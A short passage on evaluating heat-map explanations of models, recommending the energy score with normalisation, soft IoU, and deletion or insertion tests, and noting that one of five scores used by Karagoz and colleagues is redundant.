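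The energy score is reasonable for heat maps that people will view in colour, provided that the evaluator normalises the values as the display does. The evaluator should also use a score that penalises missed area, such as soft IoU. To find out what the model relied on, an evaluator needs a test that reruns the model, such as deletion or insertion, and should repeat it with several replacement values.

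Reporting several scores helps only if they measure different things. Karagoz and colleagues computed five scores but used four for their rankings, because the fifth, the share of energy on the background, is one minus the energy score.
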